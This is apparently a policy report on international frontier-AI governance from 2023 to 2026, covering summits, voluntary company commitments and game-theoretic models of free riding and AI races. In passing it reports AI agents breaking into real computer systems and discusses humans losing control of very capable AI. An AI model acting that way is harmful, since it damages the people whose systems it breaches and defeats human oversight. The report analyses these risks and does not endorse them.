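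The summit at Bletchley Park followed days later, in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to study the risks together and to meet again. The United States and China have not both supported such a direct warning about frontier AI in any later summit text.

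The Seoul summit of May 2024 added innovation and inclusion to safety on the agenda. China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, with thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

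France hosted the next meeting, in Paris in February 2025, and named it the AI Action Summit. Much of the programme covered investment, jobs and energy. About 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

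India used its AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 to move the subject further towards development and access. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the final declaration, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Support was wider probably in part because governments with opposing views on regulation found it easier to agree on spreading the benefits of AI than on restraining its developers.

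Safety became central to the discussion again in autumn 2026, after AI agents broke into real computer systems. The UN Security Council met on AI on 23 September. That month President Trump hosted American technology executives who accepted a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to the AFP report *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (The Express Tribune, 2026). The United States and China also opened a channel for AI incidents that year, but many other governments wanted something broader.

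### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders published a short statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

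The proposed institution would go well beyond any existing AI body, but the leaders promise very little, since a government could "explore" the idea by holding a meeting and then reject it. The institution's tasks are also worded cautiously. A body that enables verification might only publish methods for others to use, whereas carrying out verification would require inspectors and access to companies. Convening states when a model crosses a threshold would give governments a chance to respond but would not oblige them to stop the developer.

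The request on testing has a similar weakness. The leaders include "mandatory" testing in a list of things that companies should put in their own safety protocols, but they do not say which authority would require the tests or what would happen to a model that failed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) nevertheless describes the statement as a call for mandatory testing before release. The leaders' request for independent evaluators to have "sufficient access" is more useful, since an outside tester can learn little without it.

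The Finnish presidency's list has leaders or ministers from 20 countries, plus Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later, perhaps because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, or because the statement remained open to new supporters.

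The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September. The supporters therefore govern a large share of the people frontier AI could affect but few of the companies that build it. A government that had not signed could still support international action. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the United Kingdom's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies.

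### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, the Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) after French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting. Heads of state and government signed it alongside companies, which normally cannot sign treaties.

The first news reports gave a different list of signatories from the one governments later published. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies. The official list of 10 November 2026, in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has nine of each:

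- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom are new on the official list, and the Japanese company Sakana AI is missing from it. Five of the listed states had also supported the Call for Control, so at least 24 countries have backed one or both texts. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions.

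The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and strict compliance with safety standards, but they leave those standards to be "established or recognized by competent national authorities". If a country has no such standards, its companies have nothing to comply with. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the United States, whose government did not sign and has passed no frontier AI law. Signatory governments could set standards for models sold in their own markets, but those standards might differ between countries.

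The promise on outside testing is weaker still. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Without a definition of "appropriate", a company can probably continue whatever testing it already does. The governments also accept some loose duties, such as exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents.

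Some of the other promises are firmer. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This covers the period before release, which the Council of Europe convention mostly leaves out. It would not cover copies of open-weight models, which anybody can download and run. The developers only acknowledge the danger that users will strip safeguards from such copies. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers, including company employees, to raise concerns without retaliation. An outsider could check whether a government had set up such a channel more easily than whether it had kept a promise to cooperate.

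### Bridgetown and a deadline of one year

Barbados hosted a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown two weeks after the Paris meeting. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments there for a "globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within the next year. The Express Tribune reports that he wanted credible, independent oversight to support the framework, and suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements.

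Guterres cannot impose the deadline on governments, and his term ends before it, on 31 December 2026. UN members had not yet chosen his successor when he spoke. He said he would advise the next secretary-general that controlling AI was necessary for humanity to keep control of its world.

A year would also be very short for a treaty. The Council of Europe took about five years to get from its first study to a treaty open for signature, and the High Seas Treaty took at least as long to negotiate. Guterres asked for a "framework", which does not have to mean a framework convention. A General Assembly resolution or a declaration could meet the deadline, because neither needs ratification. Governments could negotiate binding rules afterwards, although nothing would oblige them to.

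The summit's own text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, concentrated instead on getting governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, the world's poorer regions, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants proposed shared regional pools of GPUs so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Many of these countries have reason to negotiate safety and access together, since a country without computers or experts cannot test the models its people use.

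### Whether signatories keep voluntary promises

The Seoul commitments offer the best evidence on whether companies keep such promises, because they included a deadline. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had published safety frameworks. All twelve had signed in Seoul, so eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft when the Paris summit began in February 2025, and later missed its own deadline for the final version.

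Most of the leading American developers therefore kept their promise, but not all of them did so because of the Seoul summit. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their first frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published one a few days before the summit. The other nine companies published theirs later. The promise may have influenced them, although pressure from customers or expected laws could have had the same effect.

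A published framework can also leave a company plenty of freedom, because the company sets its own thresholds and can change them when competition makes them harder to keep. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Both changes concern the hardest part of the Seoul commitments, the promise not to develop a model whose risks a company cannot control.

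The Seoul text names no body to settle disputes over compliance and sets no penalty for breaches. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises on transparency when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing full safety information. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments.

Companies made a separate set of promises to the White House in 2023, and these have been assessed more systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These low scores could exaggerate the failure, because a company may protect its weights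 well without disclosing it, but they do show that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its promises.

This record supports the main criticism of the Paris Call, made by the French AI safety group CeSIA, that it has no means of enforcement. The text sets no penalties, deadlines or common limit on the risk that a model may pose. A company that continued its current practices could probably claim to be keeping most of the Call's promises.

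There is still a good case for taking voluntary steps first. Governments and companies can agree them in weeks, while AI models change faster than most treaties enter into force. Voluntary steps also let cautious signatories try a rule before it becomes law. Companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and California imposed a similar duty on the largest developers the following year. The EU's code of practice also calls for its signatories to write such frameworks. Without the frameworks companies had already published, legislators would have had less idea what to require.

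But this sequence depends on a legislature willing to turn the promises into law. Voluntary promises can also delay a law if governments point to them as a reason to wait. They have the least effect on the companies that most need rules, since a company that expects to break a promise can decline to make it, as Google and Meta could in Paris without giving up any customers. The Seoul deadline at least let outsiders count which companies had published a framework. The Paris Call has no deadline, so its supporters will find it harder to show that it has changed anything.

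## Why a state will fund research alone but regulate only with others

A government that stays out of an AI agreement can still benefit from it, since a model that other governments have made safer is safer for its own people too. It also avoids the cost of restraining its own companies. This is the usual explanation for why common rules lag behind research funding, and it has three premises:

- A state keeps much of the gain from the research it funds, as new companies, tax revenue, skilled workers and military strength.
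- A state that restrains its own developers bears most of the cost, through slower growth and perhaps a lost lead over rivals.
- Much of the added safety goes to other states, whether or not they restrain anybody.

A self-interested government would then fund research on its own but wait for other governments before regulating. Safety of this kind is a public good: nobody can be kept from enjoying it, and one country's enjoyment leaves no less for the rest. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) warn that states and companies may free-ride by relying on others' safety measures while spending too little on their own.

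### An example with ten states

Suppose ten identical states each decide whether to regulate their AI developers. Each state that regulates gives every state, itself included, a benefit of 1 (in arbitrary units), but takes a loss of 3.5. A state that regulates alone gains 1 and loses 3.5, so it ends up 2.5 worse off. If all ten regulate, each gains 10 and loses 3.5, so each ends up 6.5 better off.

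Each state still does better by refusing to regulate, whatever the others do. If the other nine regulate, a state gets 6.5 by joining them and 9 by refusing. If nobody else regulates, it gets minus 2.5 by regulating and 0 by refusing. Refusing is better by 2.5 in both cases, so nobody regulates and all ten get 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, where each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would.

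Suppose that a research programme also costs 3.5 but returns 5 to the state that funds it. The state gains 1.5 whatever the others do, so it needs no treaty. If nobody else benefits from the research, it is worth only half as much to the world as one state's regulation, which is worth 10, but states fund it because the benefit comes back to them.

The example also helps explain why governments outside Europe have pooled so little money for AI research. A government does not need partners for research that pays for itself at home. The state in the example gets back 5 for the 3.5 it spends, so it will fund the research even if its rivals learn a great deal from it. Some other research does not pay for itself at home because other countries can use the results for free, and economists have long expected governments to underfund basic science for that reason.

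### How large an agreement can hold together

No authority can make a state join a treaty, and few can make it comply. Barrett therefore argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that treaties to protect shared resources have to be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given what the others do.

In models of such agreements, members usually do whatever is best for the group. If one member of the ten-state agreement regulates, it loses 3.5 and every member, itself included, gains 1, so the group benefits only if it has at least four members. The table shows what happens at different sizes if all members regulate.

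| Members | Each member's gain | Each outsider's gain | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 26 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 32.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 9 | 58.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | – | 65 |

Only an agreement among exactly four states lasts. If one of the four left, the other three would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop regulating and the state that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider gets 4 and would get only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out. An agreement among five would not last because any member could get 4 instead of 1.5 by leaving while the other four continued. The states end up with a total of 26 instead of 65, and the four that regulate gain less than the others.

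All ten states could threaten to stop regulating if any of them left, but nobody would believe them. After one departure, the remaining nine would still gain 5.5 each by continuing to regulate, and they would lose that gain if they stopped. The threat works in a group of four only because the remaining three would be better off stopping. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two different models and reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion, that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource.

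Paying outsiders to join does not solve the problem by itself. A fifth state's regulation would bring the four members 4 in total, more than the 2.5 it would need in compensation. But each member would have to pay about 0.6 and would be left with a gain of about 0.9, while it could get 4 by leaving and letting the others regulate and pay. Barrett finds more generally that such payments have almost no effect on how much cooperation a self-enforcing agreement can sustain.

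Penalties can work better. Once there are four members, an outsider is always 2.5 better off than it would be if it joined. A penalty of more than 2.5 on outsiders therefore makes joining worthwhile for each remaining state until all ten are members. With a penalty of 3, for example, the last outsider would get 6 by staying out and 6.5 by joining.

The size of the penalty often depends on how many states impose it. Suppose each member reduces each outsider's payoff by 0.5, perhaps by limiting trade. Four members could impose a penalty of only 2, and the agreement would stay small. Six could impose 3, which would persuade a seventh state to join and raise the penalty for the remaining outsiders. Barrett says this turns participation into a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what most others are doing. The difficulty is then getting enough states to join that the others want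 to join too.

Penalties also have to be credible. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommended separate treaties for individual greenhouse gases instead. For AI, the most obvious penalty would be restricting access to markets or advanced chips, which would also hurt companies that sell to the penalized country.

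### Whether one success or one failure decides

The ten-state example assumes that each state's regulation adds the same amount of safety. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods do not work this way. The largest single contribution sets the level of a best-shot good for everyone, while the smallest sets the level of a weakest-link good. For example, if each landowner builds the section of a flood wall in front of their own plot, the wall protects the town only up to the height of its lowest section.

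The difference affects whether an agreement can last. Suppose regulation still costs 3.5, but each state gains 10 if all ten regulate and nothing if even one refuses. When the other nine regulate, a state gets 6.5 by joining them and 0 by refusing, so no state has a reason to cheat and the agreement needs no penalties. But a state that expects even one refusal will not regulate either, because it would lose 3.5.

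Now suppose that a single safety discovery costs 3.5 and is worth 5 to each of the ten states. Any state would pay for it if no other did, but each would prefer that another state paid. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free riding would be greatest for best-shot goods and least for weakest-link goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this.

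Safety research is mostly a best-shot good, because developers in California and Hangzhou could both use a method for detecting deception by a model that a laboratory in London discovers. Free riding could therefore be a worse problem for safety research than for rules, and funding may not always be the easier part. The small budgets for shared safety research fit this explanation, although governments may simply not consider the work urgent.

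Governments may also have reasons not to share what they discover. Blomquist and colleagues note that a better understanding of how models work internally can help developers both control them and make them more capable, so a leading state might help a rival by publishing its safety research. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) adds that a joint study of how AI could attack a country's power grid or networks might require that country to reveal weaknesses in them. Procedures for responding to incidents and for shutting models down are easier to share, because they do less to make models more capable.

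Preventing a catastrophe is closer to a weakest-link good. If one developer lost control of a very capable system, careful developers elsewhere might not be able to protect their own countries. But only a developer with a system that capable could cause the catastrophe, and few countries have frontier developers. A treaty on this danger would need those few countries far more than the rest of the UN's members, which makes Barrett's finding about large groups less discouraging. The number of countries needed could rise if such models become cheaper to develop or if companies release them for anyone to download.

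Everyday misuse is closer to the original example, because each state that makes its developers block fraud or hacking removes some of the harm, even if other states do nothing.

Rivalry between states can make regulation hard to agree. If frontier safety were only a weakest-link good among a few states, agreement should be fairly easy, because each would want to restrain its developers once the others had. But suppose that a state that alone refused to regulate also won a military or economic lead worth 7. It would then prefer refusing, at 7, to regulating with the others, at 6.5, and the prisoner's dilemma would return.

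### What a race adds

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI does not, the result is a disaster for everyone.

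A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, losing the race is as bad for the team as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, because a team can gain at most one point by giving up safety altogether.

The most surprising result concerns what the teams know about each other. These are the probabilities of disaster that the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give for two teams:

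| Weight of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Teams that know both can see when the race is close, and the leader then chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. At full enmity, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, a team with the same lead chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%.

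A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a reckless team wins only if its rivals are weak too. Private knowledge is therefore at least as safe as shared knowledge when enmity is at its highest. But the last row shows the reverse, and Armstrong and colleagues say that sharing information can reduce the danger when skill matters little and enmity is low.

The result depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states instead of teams and adds luck, so that the weaker state sometimes wins. It finds that a race is more dangerous when the states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, but only if small leads decide the race. Otherwise it is less dangerous, because states that learn they are far apart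 compete less, and this outweighs the danger of learning that they are close. Governments that told each other how advanced their models were could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much a small lead improved the chance of winning.

Being behind in a race may matter as much as knowing that one is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind led people to choose unsafe development when pairs of them repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe options. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states, implies that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or if a state is not very capable, a state that has fallen behind will not use a risky technology until it catches up.

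Free riding and racing are separate reasons for going too fast. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compared them in a scenario with three companies, each of which bears only part of the danger it creates and wants to beat the others to a prize. When they race, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. Under a common rule that is best for all three, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%.

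Gan attributes about 65% of that difference in risk to the contest for the prize and the rest to the companies ignoring the danger to each other. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the contest accounts for 44%. These shares average two ways of separating the causes. They are not forecasts, because the inputs are assumptions about a possible future, but they suggest that the ten-state example, which has no prize, leaves out a large part of the problem. States would also differ from Gan's companies, because a government has to consider its whole population and not just profits.

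### When restraint pays alone

The argument that states will wait for each other assumes that most of the benefit from restraint goes abroad. In the ten-state example, a state will regulate alone if its own benefit exceeds 3.5, even if every other state free-rides. A state could have such a benefit from regulating AI if an unsafe system endangers its developer's own country first. Engineers test new models in that country, and an accident during testing might do most of its damage nearby.

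Other technologies have followed this pattern. Blomquist and colleagues point to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which led the United States to improve safety at home before the lessons from it reached international standards. The national AI laws in Japan, South Korea and Italy also show that governments do not always wait for a treaty. These laws are weak evidence about frontier AI, however, because a country with few frontier developers gives up little by regulating them. California is a better test because many of those developers are based there. It acted alone, but its 2025 law costs companies much less than a limit on development would.

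*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a state would stop developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost all economically relevant work, for as long as a pause lasts. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control and sets the value of a safe win at 1. If a government considered losing control ten times as bad as a safe win is good, its expected loss from racing would be 1.5. That is more than it could gain by winning, so it would pause if its rival had paused.

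A state that pauses while its rival keeps racing removes only part of the danger, so it must fear a larger loss for pausing alone to make sense. Roussel and colleagues find four possible situations. Both states pause if they fear a catastrophe enough, and both race if they fear it too little, especially when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of fear, the leader may pause while the state behind it races, or each may be willing to pause only if the other does.

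They also argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters from researchers and opinion polls. These are thin evidence of how governments estimate the danger, which is what matters in the model. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it can be done safely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials who see the same danger could instead accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

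A leading state may also have more room to slow down than people usually assume. Part of a follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and if the leader pauses, the follower has less and less left to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, describes a scenario in which a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. These figures depend on an assumed rate of copying, which nobody has measured, but the argument implies that pausing alone does the leader limited harm at first and becomes dangerous later, as the lead disappears.

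*Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and argues that racing is against a state's own interest. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) One reason is that racing makes rivals more likely to race too, so the state gains a smaller lead than it expected and faces more danger. This is persuasive if the rivals would otherwise have held back, but a government that believes they will race anyway has no such reason to slow down.

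### When each would restrain if the others did

If every state would regulate as long as the others did, the states have an assurance problem, in which all are willing to cooperate and lack only confidence in each other. Leaders of AI companies have described their own position in this way. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if all his rivals joined, and he replied "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

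In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and model two firms that are each unsure whether the other would ever stop. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. When trust is intermediate, they may stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two firms that would both prefer to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

Detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped does not always help. At intermediate levels of trust, a firm that expects to find out quickly may wait for its rival to stop first, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Faster detection solves this problem only once it is so fast that a firm gains very little by waiting.

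The level of danger also affects which problem the rivals face. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves at a steady rate. If disaster is unlikely enough, racing is the only stable outcome. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what the firms expect. At high risk, only restraint is stable. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, two governments that disagreed only about the size of the risk could act differently, with one willing to hold back if assured that its rival would too, and the rival determined to race.

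An assurance problem is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because an agreement only has to convince each side that the other will keep it. Rivals may also be able to make restraint more attractive by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries if the follower gives up one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement. A pact on frontier AI would be difficult, though, if the shared discoveries also helped the follower build more capable models.

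### Ozone rules and climate money

The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can agree on strict common rules quickly. In 1985 scientists found that the ozone layer over Antarctica had thinned dramatically. Within two years governments had negotiated the protocol, which covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. According to *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, the chemicals threatened by the treaty supported American industries worth more than $350 billion in today's money. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that 24 countries took part at the start, in 1987. Every UN member later ratified the protocol, and the world had phased out CFCs by 2010.

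Several of the conditions that make regulation hard in the ten-state example were missing for CFCs. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* notes that companies had reasonable substitutes and that most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Some influential states expected to gain even by acting alone, so in the example their own benefit would already be above 3.5. The danger was also easy to explain, since a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer, and scientists agreed on the cause.

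The treaty then changed the incentives of the remaining states. Its members restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so a company could not escape the rules by moving to a non-member and selling back to members. *Earth stewardship* partly credits the threat of these restrictions for the treaty's success. It is harder to say how much the treaty sped up the phase-out, because some countries, including the United States, were already regulating the chemicals.

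Frontier AI lacks most of these advantages. Researchers disagree about the size of the largest risks, and a company that stopped building more capable models would have no close substitute to sell. But as in the ozone case, a state can have its own reasons to act before everyone else does.

Poorer countries would join the ozone agreement only if richer ones paid for the switch to other chemicals. Barrett argues that the main difficulty therefore moved from getting rich countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to pay poor countries to cut theirs.

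Climate finance has had the same difficulty on a much larger scale. In 2009 rich countries promised that by 2020 they would provide $100 billion a year to help poorer ones cut emissions and adapt to climate change. By the OECD's count they provided about $83 billion in 2020 and did not reach the target until 2022. Much of the money came as loans. The promise was collective, with no agreed share for each country, so a government that gave little could blame the others for the shortfall.

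The same governments spent heavily on clean energy at home, where their own workers and companies benefited. A government that sends money abroad gets only a share of the climate benefit, much as it does with regulation in the ten-state example, so it has the same incentive to free ride. The regional computing pools that participants proposed at the Bridgetown summit would face this problem if they relied on rich countries for money. Although the pools are a kind of research funding, a government that paid for them would be buying chips mainly for other countries to use.

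## Where governments disagree about risks and rules

Free riding and racing can block an agreement even among governments that agree about the danger. But governments also disagree about how much harm AI is likely to do and whether any international body should make rules for it. A government that thinks the risk is small may refuse an agreement even if every other state would keep it.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

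France held the presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 and used it to call a meeting on AI and international security. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI gives more people access to cyber, biological and chemical expertise they could use to do harm, which would make AI a matter for the Council.

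Shang and Tan (2026) summarised the speeches of the UN Security Council's five permanent members in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, for Xinhua, China's state news agency. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) adds Liberia's speech.

| Country | Main concern | Who should make rules |
|---|---|---|
| France | AI is advancing faster than people can assess and control it | States together, within the UN |
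| United Kingdom | Unsafe models and companies that disclose too little | Governments |
| China | A few powers could use AI to dominate others | All countries, through shared global governance |
| United States | Fast progress could become an excuse for a pause | No international authority |
| Russia | Humans could lose control of AI | Each state for itself, with international talks by consensus |
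| Liberia | The Council could wait until it is too late | The Council has a role, but should avoid both too much regulation and too little |

The speakers disagreed more about who should act than about whether AI is dangerous. Russia wanted humans to keep control of AI, but its position on international rules was close to the American one, because it could block any rule that needed consensus. The meeting was a briefing, so nobody had to vote on these positions.

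### Whether restraint would hand the lead to a rival

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, for President Trump, AI is a race in which staying ahead of China counts most. The argument behind this view has four premises: leading in AI brings great power or wealth, rules would slow the leader, the rival would not keep to the same rules, and the leader would not find out in time. If all four are true, a leading country that accepts a common rule loses its lead and gets little safety in return.

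Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has defended the first premise by saying that American laboratories needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But being first may matter less than using a technology widely. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained most from past general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the whole economy, even when others had invented them. His examples did not include a technology that could speed up its own development. If AI comes to do most AI research, a lead of a few months could grow quickly, and Ding's argument would be much weaker.

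A limit on training would slow the leader considerably, while a duty to report incidents would cost a large company very little. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice and are still among the leading developers. An accident could slow a country more than regulation would. American regulators approved no new reactor construction for more than three decades after the Three Mile Island accident, although orders for reactors had already been falling.

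Bessent's own assessment of China also weakens the premise. He told CNBC that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If so, the United States could probably spend a few extra weeks testing each model without losing its lead. But the gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in chips, so officials may reasonably worry about longer delays.

The claim that a rival would cheat has some historical support. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran a very large programme to make them. But China has its own reasons to restrain AI, because a government that controls information so closely would not want systems it cannot control. Since 2023 it has required security assessments for public AI services that could influence opinion. Those rules protect the Communist Party more directly than they prevent catastrophes,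 so they are only weak evidence that China would keep an agreement on frontier AI.

Some kinds of cheating would be hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, and foreign intelligence agencies can look for data centres of that size. It would be harder for them to find out whether a company had skipped a safety test. Cheating on a rule about computing power would therefore be easier to detect than cheating on a rule about testing. Undetected cheating also matters less if it brings only a small advantage.

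China could make a similar argument. If both countries accepted the same limit today, China might never catch up, so Chinese officials could see the proposal as a plan to preserve the American lead. Neither argument rules out every agreement. The two countries could, for example, exchange information about accidents without either losing its position in the race.

### What the United States will accept

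Trump made his broadest statement against regulation on 19 November, to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum in Shenzhen. He called AI "almost completely good", with some "bad elements" that needed careful management, but he said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" and that the United States would not allow it. Business Standard reported the remarks in *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). According to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), he named no rule that he wanted to withdraw and no new action in the published excerpts. So it is unclear whether he would count a duty to report incidents as "robust" regulation.

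But his administration has accepted lighter measures. In September Trump hosted the technology executives who accepted a voluntary code of conduct, and he agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents. He may therefore object more to compulsory rules than to guardrails in general.

The American government also objects to rules because of who would make them. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A government with that view could accept a narrow agreement with China but reject the same text from a UN body, because the UN body might later expand it.

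The United States regulates much more strictly when the burden falls on its rivals. On 16 November, three days before Trump met President Xi Jinping of China in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rule is meant to keep China and other American adversaries from using American-designed chips in overseas data centres, some of which rent computing power to Chinese companies.

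Business Standard names Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as the countries whose data centre operators would need American licences. The rule therefore reaches well beyond the United States without a treaty, much as California's car exhaust limits had effects outside California. The United States can do this because American companies design most of the advanced chips that others want.

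Chinese developers can rent chips abroad that they could not buy. If chip controls cut off this access and slow them down, American companies could have more time for safety testing without losing their lead.

The new controls could also make an agreement with China harder. In September, Asia Times (2026) described a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American controls would push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could still buy under licence, as Chinese companies tried to build their own supply. If China depends less on American chips, the United States has less to offer in return for restraint. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new controls would test the improvement in US-China relations.

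### What China asks for

China set out its position in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. It calls for tests based on a system's level of risk and for people to keep control of AI. It also supports UN discussions about an international institution and asks for a larger voice for developing countries. It opposes exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" that obstruct other countries' AI development. The last point was clearly aimed at American chip controls, which had begun a year earlier.

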